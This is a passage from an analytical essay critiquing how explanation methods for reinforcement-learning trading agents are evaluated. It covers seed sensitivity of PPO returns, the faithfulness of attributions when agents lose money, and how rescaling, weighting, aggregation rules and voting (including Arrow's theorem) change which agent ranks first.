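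Portelli also reports agreement after grouping the indicators into families. Six of the twelve comparisons between the three related explainers then give a correlation of 1. He warns against taking these values literally, because there are few families and many ties. With three families and no ties, two random rankings would be identical one time in six.

He also presents the direction of the effects as stable. For PPO, the lower Bollinger band of Boeing made a positive contribution in every window. But a contribution in his formula is a fixed weight multiplied by a rescaled attribution. If the attributions run from 0 to 1, as they do after the usual form of this rescaling, a feature's contribution can never change sign, whatever the data.

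Portelli's written interpretation does not match the results for the families either. He writes that momentum contributes positively in sustained upward trends, but in his table momentum's usual contribution is negative for A2C, PPO and TD3, and for TD3 it is strongest in bullish periods. He also writes that the largest contributions come from momentum and trend, but the table ranks volatility bands first for all four agents. Three of the table's twelve effects are supposedly strongest in the bearish regime, but that regime seems to have lasted a single day, and a 60-day average cannot isolate the effect of one day.

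### Profit that depends on the random seed

Even a sound regression would explain the returns of only one trained network, and those returns may depend heavily on chance. Djomo Goimba (2026), in *Seed Sensitivity and Risk Efficiency in PPO-Based Portfolio Allocation*, trained the same PPO agent five times, changing only the random seed, and tested the resulting agents on 412 trading days from July 2024 to March 2026. The agents divided their money among Apple, Microsoft, Nvidia, Amazon and Alphabet.

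| Seed | Total return | Sharpe ratio | Largest fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 10.1% | 0.34 | 29.4% |
| 123 | 74.3% | 1.29 | 31.0% |
| 456 | 132.6% | 1.78 | 29.0% |
| 789 | 35.5% | 0.69 | 32.5% |
| 999 | −11.4% | −0.16 | 28.6% |
| Average | 48.2% | 0.79 | 30.1% |

The Sharpe ratios have a standard deviation of 0.69, almost as large as their average. A researcher who had trained only with seed 456 could have published an agent that more than doubled its money. With seed 999, the same method lost money. (Portelli also used seed 42, but that does not make his agents unlucky, because the same seed produces a different network in a different experiment.)

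The agents' trading style may explain much of the spread in results. On average, their portfolios were about as concentrated as one split equally between 1.7 stocks, so results depended heavily on which companies a network happened to favour. They also traded so often that fees of 0.1 per cent would have cost nearly 8 per cent of the portfolio a year.

Djomo Goimba found that four simple strategies all had higher Sharpe ratios than the PPO average, from 0.81 for buying equal amounts and holding them to 0.94 for favouring recent winners. This does not show that PPO is worse, because the average over five seeds has a standard error of about 0.34 and differences this small could easily be chance. The minimum-variance comparison is also doubtful. That strategy never put more than 20.2 per cent into one share, so it was almost identical to an equal split, but its reported return is 52.3 per cent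 against 33.6 per cent for the equal split.

The spread may be smaller for Portelli's agents, because they chose among thirty companies instead of five and trained for 600,000 steps instead of 30,000. But his PPO agent's largest fall was more than twice that of FinRL's version, so chance in training may matter for his agents too. If an agent's profit came partly from a lucky seed, layer 4 would attribute that part of the profit to whichever indicators the agent was using at the time.

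A researcher could make a better comparison by training twenty agents with different seeds and testing whether those that relied more on momentum earned more over the same days. Market-wide movements would affect all twenty and largely cancel out. Twenty agents would be enough for only two or three predictors. Because they would all have traded through the same year, the researcher would also need other test periods to find out whether the result holds in a falling market.

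### When the agent loses money

Portelli describes a strong match between attributions and realised performance as evidence of "financial faithfulness". This is reasonable for the returns the agent was trained on, because training pushes an agent towards profitable signals, and an explanation that highlights signals unrelated to those returns may well be wrong. But a signal can be profitable for eleven years and then stop. An agent that keeps following it will lose money, and an accurate explanation should still identify that signal.

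Suppose an agent buys whenever the relative strength index is high and loses 20 per cent in a year. One explainer correctly attributes the purchases to the index. Another wrongly attributes them to a trend signal that happened to do well that year. The second explanation matches the sources of profit better, but the risk manager needs the first to know what to fix. An evaluation should therefore not mark down a faithful explanation because the agent lost money.

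The correlation Guan and Liu use would be low for this agent even with a perfect explainer, because the agent valued the wrong signal. That suits their purpose of measuring how well agents predict returns. But the correlation is not a valid grade for Integrated Gradients, since a low value can come from a poor agent, a poor explainer or both.

Portelli's regression is fairer to losing agents in principle. If the agent loses more when it relies more on the index, the weight is negative and the fit can still be good. But the regression can detect this only if the agent's reliance varies. If the agent relies on the index equally every day and loses steadily, the attribution never changes and cannot account for any change in returns. Beechey and colleagues' outcome values avoid this problem because they compare what the agent would earn with and without the feature in the same state.

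Portelli also describes a test that builds a simple strategy from the highest-ranked features and checks whether it performs well. In such a strong test year, almost any strategy that mostly held shares would have passed. Comparing the feature-based strategy with a similar one built from the lowest-ranked features would remove some of the effect of the strong year. But the comparison would still favour explanations that identify profitable signals over those that identify the signals the agent used.

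A fairer test would apply the same standard to profits and losses. If an explanation attributes an agent's profits or losses to the relative strength index, replacing the index with its average value should reduce those profits or losses on days the researcher did not use to produce the explanation. The researcher would need to repeat the test with several seeds and in more than one kind of market, since a single year's result could be luck.

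## What happens when the criteria are combined

Portelli does not merge his four layers into one score, but his tables contain enough figures to do so. Either PPO or TD3 can come out as the easiest agent to explain, depending on how the layers are combined. The choices that determine the result look like technical details, and few readers of a final score would think to ask about them.

The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), written with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, sets out ten steps for building a composite indicator. The steps were designed for ranking countries, but they also apply to scoring explanations, and four of them have the most influence on which explanation ranks first.

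1. **Choosing the measures.** Anything left out gets a weight of zero.
2. **Rescaling them.** This fixes how big a difference on one measure has to be to count as much as a given difference on another.
3. **Weighting them.** The OECD handbook calls weights value judgements, whatever method produces them, and points out that equal weights are still weights.
4. **Combining them.** The formula decides how far a strong result can make up for a weak one.

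### A score for the four agents

The calculation below, which is not in Portelli's thesis, takes one figure from each of his layers and a second from layer 2 for later use. Explainer agreement is the average of his three Kendall's τ values for each agent. Stability is the RIS of SHAP, where lower is better. Reward concordance is the rank correlation between the feature weights that Integrated Gradients and SHAP give in the regressions on returns. The masking gap is AUM minus AIM, which should be well above zero if SHAP has ranked the features correctly.

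| Agent | Explainer agreement | RIS of SHAP | Surrogate fidelity | Reward concordance | Masking gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2C | 0.60 | 1.325 | 0.486 | 0.873 | 0.009 |
| PPO | 0.48 | 1.059 | 0.562 | 0.883 | 0.112 |
| DDPG | 0.43 | 1.025 | 0.582 | 0.864 | 0.017 |
| TD3 | 0.63 | 1.099 | 0.570 | 0.886 | −0.005 |

Each of these figures has weaknesses of its own, which no formula can repair, so the calculation takes them at face value.

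The usual way to put them on a common scale is min-max rescaling, which gives the worst agent 0 and the best agent 1 on every measure. The score of agent $a$ is then

$$C_a = \sum_j w_j\,\frac{x_{aj} - \text{worst}_j}{\text{best}_j - \text{worst}_j}$$

where $x_{aj}$ is its result on measure $j$ and $w_j$ is the weight of that measure. For PPO's stability, the worst value is 1.325 and the best is 1.025, so the rescaled value is (1.059 − 1.325) / (1.025 − 1.325), or 0.89. The last two columns are averages of four measures with equal weights. One uses stability for layer 2 and the other uses the masking gap.

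| Agent | Agreement | Stability | Fidelity | Concordance | Masking gap | Score with stability | Score with masking gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2C | 0.85 | 0 | 0 | 0.41 | 0.12 | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| PPO | 0.25 | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 1 | 0.70 | **0.73** |
| DDPG | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| TD3 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 1 | 0 | **0.91** | 0.72 |

TD3 beats PPO by 0.91 to 0.70 when stability is used, but PPO wins by 0.726 to 0.719 when the masking gap is used instead. Both measures come from the same layer of the same thesis, and a researcher could defend using either to represent that layer.

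Replacing each tree's plain fidelity in the score with its gain over always predicting its agent's most common label has nearly the same effect. TD3 has the smallest gain of the four, so it drops from 0.88 to 0 on that measure. Even with stability back in the score, TD3 loses its comfortable lead and PPO is ahead by 0.691 to 0.688.

### Measures that count the same thing twice

Much of TD3's success comes from ranking first on explainer agreement and reward concordance. Both criteria measure whether explainers agree with each other, so half of the first score measures agreement.

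*Order in the Court* (2021), a study of explainers for language-processing models, recommends that practitioners stop using agreement between explainers to evaluate them. Several different rankings of the inputs may be equally faithful to a complex model. If so, good explainers will disagree, as three did on the toy policy, and will score poorly on agreement.

If the score omits both agreement measures and is the average of stability, the masking gap and fidelity, PPO gets 0.89, DDPG 0.73, TD3 0.54 and A2C 0.04. TD3 drops from first to third, although the data are the same.

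Overlap is easy to miss when the measures have different names. The OECD handbook suggests checking the correlations between them first, but warns against relying on correlation alone, because two measures can move together and still describe different things. *DocXEval* ran such a check. Two of its faithfulness tests each have three versions, at perturbation levels of 20, 40 and 60 per cent, and the versions of each test ranked explainers similarly. A composite that included all three versions of a test would give that test triple weight.

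### What rescaling does

Reward concordance runs from 0.864 for DDPG to 0.886 for TD3, a gap of 0.022. Explainer agreement runs from 0.43 to 0.63, a gap of 0.20. Rescaling makes both gaps exactly 1, so a difference of 0.01 in concordance counts as much as a difference of 0.09 in agreement, even though no one chose that weighting.

The concordance gap between the best and worst agents may not be real. If the 180 feature weights behind each correlation were independent observations, a correlation of this size would typically vary by about 0.02 by chance, which is nearly the whole gap. The OECD handbook mentions a drawback of min-max rescaling, that it can stretch a measure whose values lie close together and so increase its effect on the composite.

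One could average the figures without rescaling them. This is crude but not absurd, because agreement, fidelity, concordance and the masking gap are all differences, shares or correlations. The averages are then 0.52 for TD3 and 0.51 for PPO, so PPO's lead in the second score depends on the rescaling as well as on the masking gap.

Min-max rescaling also makes each agent's score depend on which other agents are in the table. Suppose the bank drops A2C, which came third in the second score and had by far the worst surrogate fidelity. The lowest fidelity is then PPO's 0.562, so PPO's rescaled fidelity falls from 0.79 to 0 and TD3's falls from 0.88 to 0.40. The new combined scores are 0.60 for TD3 and 0.53 for PPO, which reverses the order of the top two. The reversal comes from a measure on which the three remaining trees differ by only 5 days out of 251.

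An extreme value, by contrast, can hide the differences between agents, and RIS has no upper limit. If the bank added a fifth agent with an RIS of 21, as DeepSHAP had in Cart Pole, all four existing agents would score above 0.98 for stability, so their scores would hardly differ. Klein and colleagues list unbounded measures among their reasons for not averaging normalised scores.

A fixed reference point solves part of the problem. Sun and colleagues compare trading agents with the market average, so adding a new agent does not change the other agents' scores. They still had to decide how much better than the market an agent must do to earn full marks, and they chose 20 per cent because it worked well in their experiments and their industry collaborators found it reasonable. Measures of explanations could also use fixed references, such as random masking for faithfulness and always predicting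 the most common label for surrogate fidelity. By contrast, EDAS, one of the methods Chatterjee and colleagues tried, compares each explainer with the average of all the explainers under test, so its reference changes when explainers are added or removed.

### Weights as rates of exchange

In an average, the weights set how much of one measure an agent may lose in return for a gain on another. People usually choose them by asking which criteria matter most, however, and the OECD handbook treats this mismatch as an inconsistency in the way people build composites.

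In the first score, with equal weights, a rise of 0.022 in reward concordance offsets a fall of 0.096 in surrogate fidelity. Over 251 days, that fall means the tree gets the agent's behaviour wrong on 24 more days. A risk manager would be very unlikely to accept this trade-off.

Varying the weights shows how much a result depends on them. If the other three measures share the remaining weight equally, TD3 stays ahead in the first score unless stability gets more than about 70 per cent. TD3 comes first in about 92 per cent of all possible sets of weights, counting each set equally, and whenever each of the four weights lies between 10 and 40 per cent. A bank that had settled on these four measures could therefore rank TD3 first without agreeing on exact weights.

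In the second score, PPO leads only if the masking gap gets more than 24.4 per cent of the weight. Equal weighting gives it 25 per cent. When each weight again varies between 10 and 40 per cent, the result ranges from a PPO lead of 0.28 to a TD3 lead of 0.26. Publishing only the equal-weight figures would therefore present what is really a tie as a PPO lead.

The result also depends on whether the weights are equal across measures or across layers. Suppose the bank keeps all five measures. If each measure gets a fifth of the weight, PPO leads by 0.76 to 0.73, but layer 2 counts twice as much as any other layer because it has two measures, stability and the masking gap. If each layer gets a quarter, with those two measures sharing layer 2's quarter, TD3 leads by 0.81 to 0.71.

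### How much a strength can make up for a weakness

TD3's masking gap is slightly negative, and a bank might reasonably refuse to use a feature ranking that fails this test. TD3's arithmetic mean is still 0.72 because three good results offset the bad one.

The OECD handbook gives an example with two countries and four indicators. One country scores 21, 1, 1 and 1, and the other scores 6 on everything. Their arithmetic means are equal, but their geometric means are 2.14 and 6. If the first country raises one of its low scores by one point, its geometric mean goes up by 19 per cent, while the same improvement raises the second country's by only 4 per cent. A developer rewarded for a higher geometric mean would therefore have good reason to work on the agent's weakest criterion.

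Multiplying the measures does not work well with min-max rescaling, however, because rescaling gives the worst agent on each measure a 0, and a single 0 makes the whole product 0. In the first score, TD3 gets 0.90, PPO gets 0.62 and the other two agents get 0. In the second, PPO gets 0.64 and the other three agents get 0. TD3 gets 0 there because its masking gap is 0.014 below A2C's, and that small difference turns a near tie into a large lead for PPO.

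The geometric mean works better on raw figures, as long as they are all positive, because changing a measure's units then multiplies every agent's score by the same amount. For the first score, with stability as 1 divided by RIS, it gives 0.73 for TD3, 0.69 for PPO, 0.68 for DDPG and 0.66 for A2C. The order is the same as with the arithmetic mean, but the scores are much closer together. The masking gap can't be included because TD3's is negative. Dividing AUM by AIM instead of subtracting avoids this problem, and TD3 then beats PPO by 0.75 to 0.74. With the masking test included, PPO therefore ranks first by a small margin under the arithmetic mean of rescaled values and by a very large one under their geometric mean, while TD3 ranks first under the geometric mean of the raw figures.

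Rankings commonly change with the rule used to combine the criteria. Wang and Rangaiah (2025), in *Multi-Criteria Decision-Making*, describe eight ways of turning a table of criteria into one score per option and find that they can produce different rankings. The OECD handbook applies three rules, all with equal weights, to the Technology Achievement Index, a United Nations composite, for 23 countries. South Korea ranks fifth with the arithmetic mean, ninth with a rule that does not let strengths offset weaknesses, and sixteenth with the geometric mean. It had many patents but very low figures for the Internet and royalties, which probably explains most of the drop.

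The handbook recommends repeating the calculation with different measures, scales, weights and formulas, and publishing the range of results. For these four agents, PPO and TD3 would each come first in at least one version. A2C would not come first in any of the versions above.

### Portelli's ranking of the explainers

Refusing to compute a composite does not stop people from combining criteria. In his discussion of layer 2, Portelli ranks the explainers for what he calls the trade-off between fidelity and stability:

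$$\text{SHAP} > \text{GradientSHAP} \approx \text{Integrated Gradients} > \text{Saliency}$$

This is a composite without a formula. It merges two criteria into one order, and the weights are nowhere on the page.

SHAP can rank above saliency in a combined score of faithfulness and stability only if faithfulness counts for more than half. SHAP has the worst relative input stability (RIS) of the four explainers for every agent, and saliency has the best, so after rescaling SHAP gets 0 for stability and saliency gets 1. Even if SHAP is the most faithful of the four and saliency the least, which is the most favourable assumption for SHAP, equal weights give both a score of 0.5.

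Putting faithfulness ahead of stability may well be right, since a stable explanation can be wrong. Portelli also describes SHAP, Integrated Gradients and GradientSHAP as comparably robust, so perhaps he treated stability as a pass/fail test and chose the most faithful explainer that passed. He doesn't state which rule he used, though either would have been defensible if he had.

But either rule needs faithfulness results for all four explainers, and the thesis has masking figures only for SHAP. GradientSHAP and Integrated Gradients closely match SHAP over all features, so they might do about as well in a masking test. Both would then be as faithful as SHAP and more stable, and SHAP would come third. The ranking depends on the missing figures, and using a formula would at least have exposed the gap, because an average can't be computed without them.

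### Ruling out agents without averaging

One agent dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. Such a comparison needs no weights, because no sensible weighting could reverse the order. On the four measures of the first score, TD3 dominates A2C. PPO, DDPG and TD3 each do better than the other two on at least one measure, so all three remain candidates.

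This gives a partial ranking, which leaves some pairs of agents unordered. *Partial Rankings of Optimizers* (2024) discusses such rankings as an alternative to a single order. A partial ranking avoids claims that the data cannot support, but each added measure makes it more likely that a weak agent will be best at something and so remain undominated. When the masking gap is added, TD3 no longer dominates A2C, because A2C does better on that measure (0.009 against −0.005). This difference is almost certainly noise, yet it leaves all four agents undominated. A bank could ignore differences below a threshold, but it would have to choose the threshold.

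Although no other agent dominates A2C, no set of weights on the five rescaled measures puts it first. A2C beats TD3 only if the masking gap weighs more than agreement, and beats PPO only if the masking gap weighs less. Checking which agents win under at least one set of weights is therefore a stricter filter than dominance, and it still doesn't require anyone to specify the weights.

Minimum thresholds are stricter still. Suppose a bank requires explainer agreement of at least 0.5, surrogate fidelity of at least 0.5 and a masking gap above zero. A2C fails on fidelity, PPO and DDPG on agreement, and TD3 on the masking gap, so none of the four agents passes. A ranking can't show this, because one agent always comes first, even when all of them are bad.

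Thresholds do let a small difference in score decide whether an agent passes. PPO misses the agreement threshold by 0.02 and TD3 misses the masking threshold by 0.005, and both failures could easily be due to chance. A bank that doubts whether agreement means anything could drop that threshold, and PPO and DDPG would both pass. If it also required the masking gap to be clearly above zero, only PPO would pass.

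The bank's intended use should determine the thresholds. Once they have ruled out the unusable agents, averaging each remaining agent's scores is less dangerous, because a good average can no longer hide a failure that matters.

### Letting the measures vote

Another way to avoid rescaling is to rank the agents on each measure and combine the ranks. The simplest rule, the Borda count, gives an agent 3 points for each first place, 2 for each second, 1 for each third and 0 for each last. TD3 scores highest with both sets of four measures. When stability represents layer 2, TD3 gets 9 points, and PPO and DDPG get 6 each. When the masking gap represents layer 2, TD3 gets 8 points and PPO gets 7.

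With all five measures, TD3 and PPO tie on 9 points, DDPG gets 8 and A2C gets 4. If the bank then removes A2C, which is clearly last, and rescores the other three with 2, 1 and 0 points on each measure, they all get 5.

The Marquis de Condorcet, Borda's rival, preferred to compare the candidates two at a time. Doing so on the five measures gives the following results.

| Contest | Measures in favour of the winner | Result |
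|---|---|---|
| TD3 against PPO | Agreement, fidelity, concordance | TD3 wins 3–2 |
| PPO against DDPG | Agreement, concordance, masking gap | PPO wins 3–2 |
| DDPG against TD3 | Stability, fidelity, masking gap | DDPG wins 3–2 |

TD3 beats PPO, PPO beats DDPG, and DDPG beats TD3. Whichever agent the bank chooses, another agent does better on a majority of the measures. The OECD handbook recommends breaking such cycles by picking the complete ranking that agrees with the most pairwise votes. That does not help here, because three rankings tie.

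The cycle depends on a difference of two days between TD3's tree, which got 143 days right, and PPO's, which got 141. If PPO's tree had got three more days right, PPO would have beaten every other agent and won outright. A vote counts this small difference as much as PPO's large lead in the masking test. *Partial Rankings of Optimizers* describes the general problem that ranks treat a difference of 0.0001 the same as a difference of 1,000.

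No cleverer voting rule can remove all of these troubles. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that, with three or more candidates, no rule that works from rankings alone can always produce a consistent overall order and also meet these conditions:

- It accepts any combination of individual rankings.
- If every voter puts one candidate above another, so does the result.
- No single voter decides every comparison.
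- The order of two candidates depends only on how the voters rank those two, and not on who else is standing.

Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, apply the theorem to multi-task benchmarks for AI models, treating tasks as voters and models as candidates. Most ranking-based benchmarks score a model by how often it beats a randomly chosen rival on a randomly chosen task, which breaks the last condition. In their example, two models tie for first place over nine tasks. Adding a fourth model puts one of them ahead, although the original models keep the same order on every task.

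They also measured how bad the problem could get in practice. For eleven benchmarks of this type, they took the top fifth of the models and searched for weaker models whose addition would change the ranking most. In more than half of the benchmarks, at least one leading model could move by half or more of the places available. Because they searched for the worst case, ordinary additions would usually change the ranking less.

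Arrow's theorem does not cover averaged scores, but rankings based on them can still be unstable. Zhang and Hardt added random errors to the answer keys of some tasks, which blurs the scores on a task without changing which model is better at it. The more the tasks in a benchmark disagreed about the models, the more the overall ranking moved (correlation 0.96). Dropping A2C has already shown how easily a composite of explanation measures can shift. Zhang and Hardt did not study explanations, but measures of explanations disagree a great deal, so a composite of them would probably be unstable in the same way.

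Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) are more hopeful in *Beyond Arrow*, though they found many problems in a benchmark that records several metrics, such as accuracy and speed, for 23 language models on 57 exam subjects. Searching through sets of three metrics, they found a cycle in 51 of the subjects. In 44 subjects, adding one model changed the order of two others. On world history, for instance, adding a model with the lowest accuracy moved Claude 3 Opus from third place to fifth.

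They argue that Arrow's first condition is too strong, since real metrics do not produce every possible combination of rankings. Majority voting never produces a cycle if the candidates can be lined up so that each metric ranks one highest and the others progressively lower on either side of it. The rankings fit this pattern for all 57 subjects in 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of models and metrics that they tested.

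The pattern almost holds for the trading agents too. If they are ordered TD3, PPO, DDPG, then agreement, concordance, stability and the masking gap all fit. Only surrogate fidelity doesn't, because it ranks PPO last, by those two days. A bank could check for the pattern before holding a vote. If the pattern failed by so little, the bank would know not to take the cycle, or any winner, very seriously.

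### What a profile costs

Publishing the five measures side by side leaves all of these decisions to the reader. A bank can tell from the profile that A2C is a poor candidate, but it gets no rule for choosing among the other three, so the choice may depend on who argues most persuasively.

Results also become easy to cite selectively. TD3 ranks first for agreement and concordance, DDPG for stability and fidelity, and PPO for the masking gap, so the developers of each could cite a first-place result.

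Scoring the criteria separately also raises the risk of false alarms. If a researcher compares two equally explainable agents on five independent measures, each with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, the chance that at least one measure shows a "significant" difference is about 23 per cent. Four equally explainable agents form six pairs, so five measures give 30 comparisons and one or two false alarms on average. A composite fixed in advance needs only one comparison for each pair. A researcher who prefers a profile of separate scores can get similar protection by requiring stronger evidence on each measure, such as a 1 per cent risk instead of 5, but then needs more data to detect real differences.
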